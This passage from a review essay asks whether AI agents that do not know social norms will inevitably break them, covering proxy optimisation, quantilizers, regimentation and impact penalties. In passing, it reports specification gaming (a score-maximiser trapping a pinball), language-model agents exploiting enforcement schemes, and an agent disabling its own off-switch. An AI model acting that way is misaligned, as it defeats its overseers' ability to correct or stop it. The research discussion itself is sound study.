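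The argument still works for some hidden violations. The robot can recognise a gap between two cars even if it can't recognise a funeral, and a strongly asymptotically optimal robot will keep driving through such gaps as long as it keeps finding them. If there is always at least a 1 per cent chance that the cars belong to a funeral, whatever has happened before, the chance that the robot has not yet violated the norm falls towards zero. If the chance of a funeral can shrink over time, a violation may not be certain.

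A further problem is that a history of an agent's actions may not show whether it violated a norm about its reasons. For example, two programs that an official might use to award contracts could choose the same firm and produce the same history for different reasons, only one of which amounts to favouritism.

### Agents that stop exploring

In their introduction, Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that chooses actions, observes the payoff and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. This claim is too broad, as their own discussion of AIXI shows. AIXI is an idealised agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it learns and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It rules out no computable environment in advance, but it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. It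 is therefore not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not cover it.

They illustrate this with a simpler agent of the same kind, which can take two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives nothing until some unknown date, and 1 at every step from then on. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance the date will never come and a 25 per cent chance it has already come. Each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. Trying the second action once, then returning to the first if it fails, has an expected value of 0.5875, which is higher than the 0.5 from always choosing the first.

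Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It should then assign a probability of 102/103 to the date never coming. Another try would be worth at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to take the certain 1/2 from then on. If the date is step 200, the agent will never find out.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) reports that Laurent Orseau, who first proved that such agents are not asymptotically optimal in general environments, calls this the "good enough effect". People often behave the same way. One of the people who proved the theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to.

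Leike also describes a more extreme case, in which an agent starts out almost certain that any departure from a routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine gives reasonably high reward, the agent sticks to it and never discovers its mistake. If a delivery robot's routine happened to include stopping whenever people were walking in the road, the robot could follow the funeral custom indefinitely without representing it.

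Cohen and colleagues propose another way to avoid violations, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. But this removes only one source of violations. A robot that no longer explores might have settled on a route that never meets a funeral procession, or on one that cuts through every procession because that is the fastest way to its customers.

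## Does pursuing a goal drive an ignorant agent into violations?

An agent can violate a norm because doing so helps it reach its goal, not only through bad luck or curiosity. Suppose a company rewards a delivery robot only for the number of deliveries it makes in a day, and the robot's fastest route crosses a funeral procession. Waiting for the procession takes four minutes, and nothing in the reward makes up for the lost time, so a robot that plans well will cut through every time, while one that plans badly may wait by accident. If this argument is right, making the robot better at its job makes a violation more likely.

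### What happens to things the goal leaves out

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) quotes a general version of the argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, Russell writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

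The word "often" is needed because an agent that gives a variable no weight will push it to an extreme only if that helps with something it does give weight to. The delivery robot gives no weight to the mourners' feelings or to the colour of the church door. It sacrifices the mourners' feelings because waiting would delay its deliveries, but it leaves the door alone because repainting it would not speed them up.

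### A model with a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this process mathematically. The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes, each of which measures something a person cares about. More of any attribute is better for the person, and a utility function combines all the attributes into one measure of how well things are going. Each attribute has a lower bound. Raising any attribute uses up more of a limited budget, and once the budget runs out, a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

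The person gives the robot a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until its score on the proxy is as high as the budget allows. The model does not specify how the robot finds these changes, so the results do not depend on the optimisation method.

The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If quiet in a care home's lounge were one of the missing attributes, for example, the lounge would be as loud as it could get in that final state.

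1. Imagine that the world has settled, but the lounge is still quieter than the lower bound.
2. The robot could make the lounge slightly noisier. This would free some of the budget without changing the robot's score, because the proxy does not count quiet.
3. The robot could spend the freed budget on something that the proxy does count, such as the number of cups it collects, and so raise its score.
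4. The score was therefore not as high as possible, and the robot had not finished optimising.

The robot does not need to dislike quiet, or even represent it. It only has to find the changes that raise its score.

This theorem does not show that the person ends up worse off, since the lower bound might be tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition for harm. It concerns the set of all states that fit the budget and provide at least a given level of utility, ignoring the lower bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require this set to be compact for every level of utility, which means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

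If this condition holds for every level of utility, then optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Among the states that are at least as good as the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. The robot will eventually exceed that score by lowering an omitted attribute, and utility must then be below the chosen level. The theorem also shows that if the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result.

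### A recommender that counts two things out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limits on users' attention and interface space. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers give the system a proxy that counts only ad revenue and engagement.

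Suppose no attribute can fall below 0. The system starts with ad revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100, which uses the whole budget, and total utility is 16. The table shows what happens if the system raises ad revenue and engagement equally while lowering diversity and well-being equally.

| Ad revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total utility |
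|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy score also raises total utility, from 16 to 20. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in ad revenue and engagement. Between the last two rows, the proxy score rises by only about 0.1, while total utility falls by 1.9.

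### From lost value to a violated norm

The theorems are about lost value, which is different from violating a norm. Suppose the users have a norm that diversity must stay above 3, and will boycott a platform that violates it. In the table, the system violates this norm when its proxy score reaches 12.8. Total utility is then 18.8, still higher than at the start. Designers who compared total utility with its starting value would see an improvement and might not notice the violation.

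When the system violates the norm depends on what it sacrifices first. If it cuts diversity before well-being, it violates the norm at a proxy score of about 9.2. If it gives up all the well-being first, it can reach about 13.5 before it has to violate the norm. No state that satisfies the norm scores higher, so a system that continues towards 14.1 will violate the norm in either case.

The first theorem is therefore enough to predict this violation. If a norm requires an omitted attribute to stay above its lower bound, an agent that settles at the highest possible proxy score violates the norm, whether or not people are worse off overall. The second theorem does not guarantee a violation, because the recommender could make its users lonely without breaking any rule they enforce.

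Pursuing a goal leads to a violation only if the norm protects something that the goal competes for. The model assumes this competition by making every attribute draw on the same budget, but many real norms don't conflict with a given goal. The care robot that has to clear every table has a reason to move the residents' cards, but no reason to take the armchair by the window. A norm may even require more of what the agent already pursues. If the users demanded that engagement never fall below 1, the recommender would move further from a violation as it optimised.

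The theorems also do not depend on ignorance. An agent that knows a norm but gives it no weight will make the same trade-offs as one that has never heard of it. Conversely, an ignorant agent may give weight to what the norm protects. If the company rewarded its delivery robot for keeping pedestrians calm, the robot might wait for funerals without knowing that this is customary.

### How far the theorems reach

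Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that the second does not adequately explain when optimising a proxy does harm. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Neither can fall below 0, and a budget limits both. Optimising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. People who start with 3 units of each see their total fall from 6 to about 4.25, while those who start with 2 of each see it rise from 4 to the same level. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it does not distinguish the harmful one from the beneficial one. It implies only that people would lose out if beauty could fall far enough.

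The condition also excludes any utility function with a lower bound, even though a proxy can clearly do harm when the harm has a limit. With a lower bound, every state that fits the budget is better than some sufficiently low level of utility, and the set of such states is unbounded.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. If the recommender started with all four attributes at 5, the condition would hold, because total utility would be 20 and no state with zero diversity has a total above about 17.3. The condition is not necessary for harm, because it fails at the starting point in the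 table, where total utility is only 16, and optimisation still reduces utility in the end.

The theorems are also limited to the long run. They do not show whether the recommender will take a week or a century to bring diversity down to 3. At most, they support the claim that violations are inevitable in the limit. Whether violations are inevitable in practice also depends on how quickly the system optimises. Neth adds that, in the model, only the optimiser changes the world. In reality, other people and events may keep an omitted attribute from reaching its minimum.

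The model also covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy might instead include every attribute but give some the wrong weight, or it might slightly reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how the latter error can make an agent stay at an intermediate state and never reach the goal.

### Proxies that are almost right

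*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose values match people's almost everywhere. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, written |X|, and people give each state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent disagrees with them about at most a fixed share of the states. The paper calls the agent's values catastrophic if, as its optimising power grows without limit, the expected result for people approaches the worst possible state.

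Suppose people consider some states better than others but none perfect, so that no state has a value of 1. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic set of values can then pass the test whenever the permitted share of disagreement is at least 1/|X|, which amounts to one state. If a sufficiently strong optimiser values every other state correctly but gives the worst state a value of 1, it will pursue that state. A stricter test would allow no errors, so only an agent with exactly the right values could pass.

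In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, and the two ways of making only one train turn at 0.7 and 0.4. If both trains turn, they crash, which people value at 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three outcomes but value the crash at 1. It would be right about three-quarters of the possible states and would still cause the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million configurations, so training would have to guarantee over 99.9999 per cent accuracy to rule out such an agent.

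The test can be less strict if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about all of them and the worst one. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, for example, it would have to be wrong about at least 101 states. But in a version of the model where states vary continuously, no test that tolerates any error rules out catastrophic values, because the agent's values can match people's closely everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst state.

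Counting every attribute does not solve the problem either. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, but which could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The recommender could fail similarly if its proxy counted all four attributes but gave ad revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others. Ad revenue would end up close to 10 and the other attributes at about 0.1 each. Total utility would be about 10.3, which is worse than under the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being, and diversity would be far below the norm's minimum of 3.

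However, these results show only that a catastrophic set of values could pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to every proxy that omits an attribute, whereas Cross and colleagues prove that at least one bad set of values exists. They acknowledge this and expect that the most natural values to pass a strict test would suit people well. To estimate the risk, we would need to know which errors training tends to produce.

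For example, suppose training gets the value of exactly one of the four railway outcomes wrong. The outcome is chosen at random, and its value is replaced with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent will cause a crash only if the error affects the crash's value and the new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 per cent. Real training errors are unlikely to be this random, so the true probability could be much higher or lower, but a catastrophic set of values exists in either case.

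Strong optimisation makes errors more likely to matter. Suppose the world has a million states, the best of them has a value of 0.9, and training replaces 1 per cent of the values with random numbers. At least one of those 10,000 numbers will almost certainly be above 0.9, so the agent will head for a state it has misjudged. But this state is equally likely to be any of the million, so it is unlikely to be the worst. If one state in ten violates a norm, the agent has about a 10 per cent chance of ending in a violation.

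### When the goal leads to a violation

An ignorant agent's goal will reliably lead it to violate a norm if the agent optimises strongly, resources are scarce, the norm obstructs the goal and nobody corrects the agent in time. If the delivery robot has a spare hour in its schedule, for example, time is not scarce. It can wait for a funeral to pass and still deliver on time, so it has no reason to cross, although it has no reason to wait either.

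Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that people can correct at regular intervals, by changing its proxy or switching it off. In the worst case, people can do no better than switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a large amount of something they value for a tiny gain in its score. They can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers the attributes its proxy omits only as far as its gains require. The proxy should then count the attributes that currently add the most utility for a given amount of the budget, and people should update it as these change.

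In the recommender example, these are whichever attributes are smallest, so ad revenue and engagement are the right choice at first. The designers should stop the system once all four attributes reach 5. Total utility is then 20, the highest possible, and diversity is still well above 3. This works only if the system changes things slowly enough for the designers to react and doesn't prevent them from intervening. Another solution in the model is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which researchers try to approximate with penalties for side effects. But the recommender starts with no spare budget, so holding those attributes constant would leave it unable to improve anything.

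Neth suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization", in which people stop the system when total utility starts to fall. This would also stop the recommender at 5, before it violated the norm. But if the users' norm were to keep diversity above 6, the system would violate it while total utility was still rising. Somebody would have to know about the norm and check diversity separately.

Designers can also weaken the optimisation itself, as Cross and colleagues recommend. One way is to use a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. It estimates how well each action would serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top 10 per cent, or some other fixed share.

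A quantilizer that uses the top 10 per cent is at most ten times as likely as the people in its base distribution to choose any given action, and the same limit applies to all norm-violating actions combined. So if human couriers violate one of the town's norms on one delivery in 10,000, the robot will do so on at most one in 1,000. This holds even if every violation saves time and the robot does not represent any of the norms. A robot that always chose the fastest option might violate a norm on every delivery.

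*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilizers do better than maximising the score or imitating people. Quantilizers offer the best guarantee when actions may be much worse than their scores suggest, but not much better. Norm violations that the reward ignores often fit this description. The guarantee also depends on the people in the base distribution. As *when to use quantilization* explains, a teacher may forget to mention some mistakes, but should not leave out the ones they often make themselves. If the robot learned from couriers in another town, where everybody drives through processions, quantilizing would not protect this town's custom.

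Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks. In one, a pinball game, the designers wanted a high score, but not from trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it would bounce indefinitely. A system that maximised the score trapped the ball. By the designers' true measure, the quantilizers did better than the maximising systems in all three tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping-robot task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

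Finally, the guarantee weakens when the robot makes many decisions. If it makes a new choice for each delivery, even a one in 1,000 chance of a violation each time makes at least one violation almost certain within 5,000 deliveries. For the human couriers, the chance is 39 per cent.

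## When does an agent keep norms it knows nothing about?

An agent can keep a norm it doesn't know for years if something else prevents the violation, or if it never meets a situation that the norm covers. Suppose a care home gives a purchasing program access to its bank accounts and tells it to stock the kitchen as cheaply as possible. The staff would never spend the residents' money, which sits in a separate account, but nobody has told the program this. The bank rejects any transfer from that account without a resident's signature. The program could run for ten years without spending the residents' money and still have no representation of the rule against it.

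Premise 3 of the five-premise argument is that some of the actions open to the agent would violate a norm. The bank's check makes this false for transfers from the residents' account. This is a case of regimentation, because the program can no longer carry out the violation.

### Making the violation impossible

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots share a setting, have long prevented unwanted actions by design. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. Nobody could plan for every encounter, and robots that negotiated at each one might do little else. They proposed a social law, a set of restrictions that designers choose in advance and every programmer obeys, such as keeping to the right of the path. Formally, a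 social law is a list of actions, each paired with the condition under which it is forbidden.

The simplest example in the paper concerns robots that move around a square grid and have no sensors. The law requires every robot to move one square at each step along a single winding loop that visits the whole grid. Since they all move at the same speed, two robots that start on different squares stay the same distance apart along the loop and never collide. They do not need to represent one another, let alone a norm against collisions. But the law is so restrictive that, on a ten-by-ten grid, a robot must travel 99 steps to reach the square just behind it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also describe a more complicated law that allows much shorter routes, but it requires robots that can detect their neighbours.

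These guarantees hold only if every robot follows the law. In his work on stable social laws, Tennenholtz (1998) points out that following the law may be irrational for some agents when different people design them. A warehouse owner can install the same law in every robot, but a town has less control over the robots of competing delivery companies.

The alternative is to leave the violation possible and penalise it. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre compare the two methods using a game in which some moves lead to violations. Regimentation deletes those moves, while enforcement keeps them but changes the payoffs so that choosing them is irrational. In one example, a robot arm gets a payoff of 1 for a forbidden way of moving blocks and 0 for a permitted one, and enforcement swaps the two payoffs.

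Enforcement works less well on an ignorant agent, because a fine deters only an agent that expects it. If the bank allowed the transfer and fined the home afterwards, the purchasing program might avoid the account in future, but it would already have violated the norm. Somebody also has to impose the fine, and Grossi and colleagues point out that enforcers need norms of their own, which need enforcing in turn, until at some level violations are impossible or penalties are automatic. The penalties must also be hard to exploit. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents used simple enforcement schemes to their own advantage.

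Grossi and colleagues describe another option, letting an action go ahead and undoing it if the result is unacceptable. If rolling a six is forbidden, for example, the players can take back any six instead of giving up dice. This works for a payment that a bank can reverse, but not for a delivery that has interrupted a funeral.

### What the designers have to know

The bank can protect the residents' money only because somebody knew about the rule and which account it covered. Regimentation therefore requires the designers to know the norm, even if the agent does not. This is a serious limit in the care home, where the staff can hardly remember learning the rule about the cards on the corner table and so are unlikely to ask an engineer to build it in. A manager who doesn't know the lounge's rules could still keep the robot from breaking them by locking it in an empty storeroom, but would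 lose its help in the lounge. Other methods, such as penalising side effects or giving the robot a mentor, try to avoid violations without listing the norms in advance.

The barrier must also stop the agent in the right situations. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a law against dumping garbage in public places assumes that agents can identify both garbage and public places. Similarly, a device that stops delivery robots at any funeral has to detect funerals, though a railing along a known funeral route does not.

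Even a reliable barrier controls only the actions that pass through it. Noriega and colleagues observe that a bank can make an account impossible to overdraw, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes a similar problem in an online market for water rights. In such systems, programs called governors let through only the actions that the market's rules permit. But a farmer who pumps water without a right to it does so outside the market, and the people running it will find out only if somebody complains.

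The purchasing program could likewise get around the bank's check by ordering food on credit in a resident's name. If this were the cheapest way to stock the kitchen, its goal would lead it to do so. A program whose goal gave it no use for the residents' money would be much less likely to find this workaround, even with the same check in place.

### Duties to act

*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which remove some of the possible next steps based on everything that has happened so far. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it allows exactly the behaviour that the norm allows. The paper proves that for some norms, no guard can do this, even with unlimited computing power.

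One such norm requires something to happen eventually, without a deadline. Suppose a care robot has borrowed a walking frame and must return it at some point. However many days have passed, the robot could still return the frame tomorrow, so waiting one more day doesn't violate the norm. A guard that allows everything the norm allows must therefore let the robot wait today, and again on every later day. But a robot that waits every day never returns the frame, so it violates the norm even though there is no single day when the guard should have intervened.

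A guard can still enforce this norm by being stricter than the norm. If the guard rules out waiting after the tenth day, the robot has to return the frame, but it can no longer do so on the twelfth day, as the norm would have allowed. Alechina and colleagues show that such a guard can enforce these duties whenever it is possible to fulfil them.

Guards work better for prohibitions, which they can enforce perfectly if they look far enough ahead. Suppose a robot must not enter a bedroom three steps away, at the end of a one-way corridor that leads nowhere else. A guard that looks three steps ahead will keep the robot out of the corridor, but one that looks only two steps ahead will let it in and then have to block every way forward.

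In the mathematical model, a guard can make an agent act by removing the option of waiting. But a real robot may still stand motionless when a guard blocks every action except calling for help, so blocking actions cannot ensure that a robot fulfils a duty to act.

For example, the residents may expect anyone who sees a person fall to fetch help. If a robot always stands idle by the wall, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody falls in front of it, it has about a 97 per cent chance of violating this norm within a year. The manager could connect a fall detector to an alarm, so that the robot would summon help without representing the duty. But somebody would have to think of falls first, and the detector might not respond to a resident choking in a chair. Criado and colleagues describe systems that block prohibited actions but rely on sanctions to enforce obligations.

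### Norms that should remain breakable

Designers who can make a violation impossible may have reasons not to. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues argue that intelligent agents should be able to disobey norms. A driverless taxi may be right to break the speed limit if its passenger is having a medical emergency. A robot guide dog should refuse to lead its user across the road on a green signal if a car is running the red light. A speed limiter that nobody could override would keep the taxi within the limit but delay the patient.

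Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that replacing norms with unbreakable constraints can infringe people's rights and make society less safe. They say the replacement is tempting in digital settings because constraining people is easier there. Institutions can also learn from violations. If people break a rule openly in protest, the rule may need changing, and if they break it by accident, the institution may not have made clear what its rules are or who has to follow them.

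They use "disobedience" only for intentional violations, so an agent that does not know a norm cannot disobey it. A taxi that does not know the speed limit might speed during an emergency, but it would not have weighed the emergency against the limit, and it might be just as likely to speed on an ordinary trip.

How much freedom an agent should have to break norms depends on how well it recognises exceptions. If one taxi trip in 10,000 is a real emergency and the taxi mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary trips for emergencies, it will speed without good reason about 100 times for every real emergency. The speed limiter might then be safer, particularly if the taxi could call an ambulance.

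### When the goal happens to fit the norm

An agent may also keep a norm by coincidence, without any barrier. If soft soil slows a delivery robot down, the robot will stay off people's flower beds to save time. Premise 4, that nothing else steers the agent away from a violation, is false in this case because the agent's goal does. Such coincidences are more likely when a norm protects something that the agent's goal also requires.

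Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, which directly benefit other people when somebody keeps them, from silly rules, such as most dress codes, which have no direct effect on anyone's material welfare. People who keep a silly rule may still care about it deeply.

The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that watched them and copied only the steps that made the arrows work better would leave out much of this and violate Awá norms. The one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers, is mocked for it.

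An agent whose only goal is to make good arrows has no reason to avoid bright feathers, even if a norm forbids them. If ten silly rules each permit one of two equally useful options and the agent chooses at random, its chance of keeping all ten is one in 1,024. It would do better if its goal included not offending people, but then it would have to predict what offends them, which comes close to knowing the norms.

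### Why groups keep silly rules

An agent would keep unknown norms by coincidence more reliably if silly rules were rare, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model to explain why groups may have many of them. In each interaction, one member of a group is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider keeps it and loses 1 otherwise. If 60 per cent of members are punishers, belonging to the group is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per important interaction, before subtracting what members lose by punishing. If only 40 per cent are, it is worth −0.2.

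Members can leave at any time, but they have to estimate the share of punishers from their own interactions. Silly rules give them more chances to do this without risking a loss. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for each important interaction.

In one set of simulations, 60 per cent of members were punishers, but everyone was unsure of this. When punishing was only a small burden, about three-quarters of the groups where 90 per cent of interactions involved silly rules survived, keeping about 50 of their original 100 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for members because they would have lost more by staying. If members were already confident that most people would punish, silly rules were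 a burden with no benefit.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports another possible benefit. Its simulated agents learned to collect berries of 24 colours, with each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and an agent that ate it began to get only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. Because the harm came so late, agents left to themselves never learned to avoid the poison.

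In a second version, the other agents saw an agent change colour after it ate the poisonous berry. Any agent that punished it gained 15 points, and the punished agent lost 35. Agents now learned to avoid the berry. When the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, the agents avoided the poison even better, apparently because they had more practice in punishing and being punished. However, the extra taboo increased the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning, because each punishment reduced that total by 20 points.

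These agents had no built-in concept of a rule, but punishment still taught them to keep the taboos. Whether they remained norm-unaware is debatable, since they had learned which berries led to punishment. They also ate many forbidden berries before they learned this. An agent that learns this way may eventually conform to a silly rule, but it learns partly by breaking the rule first.

### Copying people who keep the norms

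An agent that copied everything the Awá men did would smoke the feathers simply because they do. Copying can therefore preserve norms whose purpose nobody can see, including some that are not silly. Köster and colleagues mention groups in Latin America who add a handful of ash when cooking maize. People there generally explain this only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A robot cook that copied them would add the ash, but it could make people ill if it left out every step that seemed useless.

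Very simple animals can copy a group's habits. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses an experiment in which female fruit flies watched other females mate and then preferred males of the same colour. The preference spread and became a local tradition. This tradition is probably not a norm, but the flies followed it without needing to represent a rule.

Copying people goes wrong when their roles differ from the agent's. A care robot that copied a woman in an armchair would sit down too, and a delivery robot that copied mourners would join their funeral procession. To copy the right person, an agent has to work out which norms apply to whom, which is part of the knowledge that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

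The agent may also copy norms that people have since abandoned. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training robots on children's stories. Even stories written ten or twenty years ago may reflect parenting norms that are now out of fashion.

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent is following a norm or just copying others. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related point about societies of language-model agents, where groups with different underlying expectations can behave identically even though some are less stable than others. In the care home, a robot that copies the staff and a robot that recognises the norm might both wait outside bedroom doors. If a new member of staff started walking in without waiting, the first robot might do the same, while the second would have a reason to keep waiting.

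### Tasks too short or narrow to meet the norm

The claim also assumes that the agent acts for long enough, or in enough different situations (premise 5). A robot that carries one tray down an empty corridor before the staff switch it off for good will probably not violate any norms. A program that can only choose chess moves will never violate the norm against crossing a funeral procession, however long it runs.

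If each delivery carries a small, independent chance of violating a norm, a robot that makes only one delivery will very likely conform. But a company that sends out 10,000 such robots for one delivery each runs the same risk of at least one violation as if a single robot had made all 10,000 deliveries.

Narrow tasks offer stronger protection if the setting is equally narrow. Slavkovik and colleagues think designers can write constraints for every possible situation only in small, controlled environments. A chess program has such an environment, but a robot that only has to carry a tray through a care home may find a resident lying on the corridor floor.

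## Can caution or asking for help stand in for knowledge of the norms?

A robot that finds a resident lying on the corridor floor may not know that it should fetch help, but it could still ask a nurse what to do. A robot that generally leaves things as they are might also avoid disturbing the cards on the corner table without knowing why they matter. If either method works, premise 4 is false, because something other than knowledge of the norm keeps the robot from violating it.

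### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when its actions disrupt the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins with two examples, an agent that has to cross a room quickly with a vase on the shortest path, and an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but only the eggs have to be broken to complete the task. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out both. With a penalty, the agent makes such a change only if the reward is large enough.

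Their penalty, called relative reachability, compares what the agent can still bring about after acting with what it could have brought about if it had done nothing:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states of the world. For each state s, R₀(s) measures how easily the agent could have reached s if it had done nothing, and R₁(s) measures how easily it can reach s after acting. In the simplest case, each is 1 if s is reachable and 0 otherwise.

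Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room, and the vase is either intact or broken. This gives 20 states. The robot can reach all of them while the vase is intact, but only ten once it has broken the vase, so the penalty for breaking it is 10/20, or 0.5. The robot will walk around the vase if the lost time lowers its reward by 0.1. But it will break eggs to make an omelette worth 5, because the penalty can never exceed 1.

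The result depends on what the designers compare the world with. If they compare it with how it was when the agent started, the agent loses reward for every irreversible change, including those that people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, so its caution leads it to violate the norm in most restaurants against removing other people's food. Designers can avoid this problem by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had skipped its latest action.

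*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalises the idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. The method gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them, rather than measuring which states it can reach. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off. The extra goals can be random. In one simulated task, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. In another task, however, the version that learned by trial and error disabled its own off-switch, because its penalty did not properly account for delayed effects.

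### Norms that an impact penalty misses

Both penalties measure how much an action changes what the agent can do later. Norms often concern something else, as these examples from a care home show.

| What the robot does | Likely penalty | What the norms require |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase to save time | High | Not to do it |
| Tells a resident that her singing is awful | Almost none | Not to do it |
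| Breaks down a door to reach someone who has fallen | High | To do it |
| Stands still while someone lies on the floor | None | To fetch help |

After insulting the resident, the robot can still enter every room and pick up every cup. If the designers included the resident's memories in the description of the world, the insult would be irreversible because she cannot unhear it, but so would a harmless remark like "good morning". To penalise only the insult, the designers would have to describe which remarks offend people, which requires knowledge of the norms.

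The cards on the corner table are a similar case. A robot that records where every card lay can put them all back, so clearing the table rules out almost no future options. The players will still object when they return and find the table bare.

Duties to act are a more basic problem. Turner and colleagues deliberately chose a comparison that gives doing nothing a penalty of zero, so an agent never loses reward for failing to help. Making the penalty heavier only makes the agent more passive. In their experiments, the agent never reached its goal once the weight on the penalty exceeded 1.

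Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from several evaluators and adjust the weight during use. Their method reduced ethical violations in text-based games, but it limits bad outcomes to a chosen rate and does not rule them out.

### Inferring what people want from the state of a room

Another approach is for the robot to look for evidence of what people have been careful to preserve. Shah's clean carpet, for example, suggests that people here do not walk on it in muddy shoes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The robot considers various things Alice might care about, simulates how she would have behaved in each case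 before it arrived, and favours those that make the present state of the room likely.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times, and someone who did not care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten. If Alice did not care, the vase would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving. If the robot initially thought it equally likely that she did or did not care, and if someone who cared would never break the vase, then on finding it intact the robot should be about 89 per cent sure that she cares. It learns much less about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

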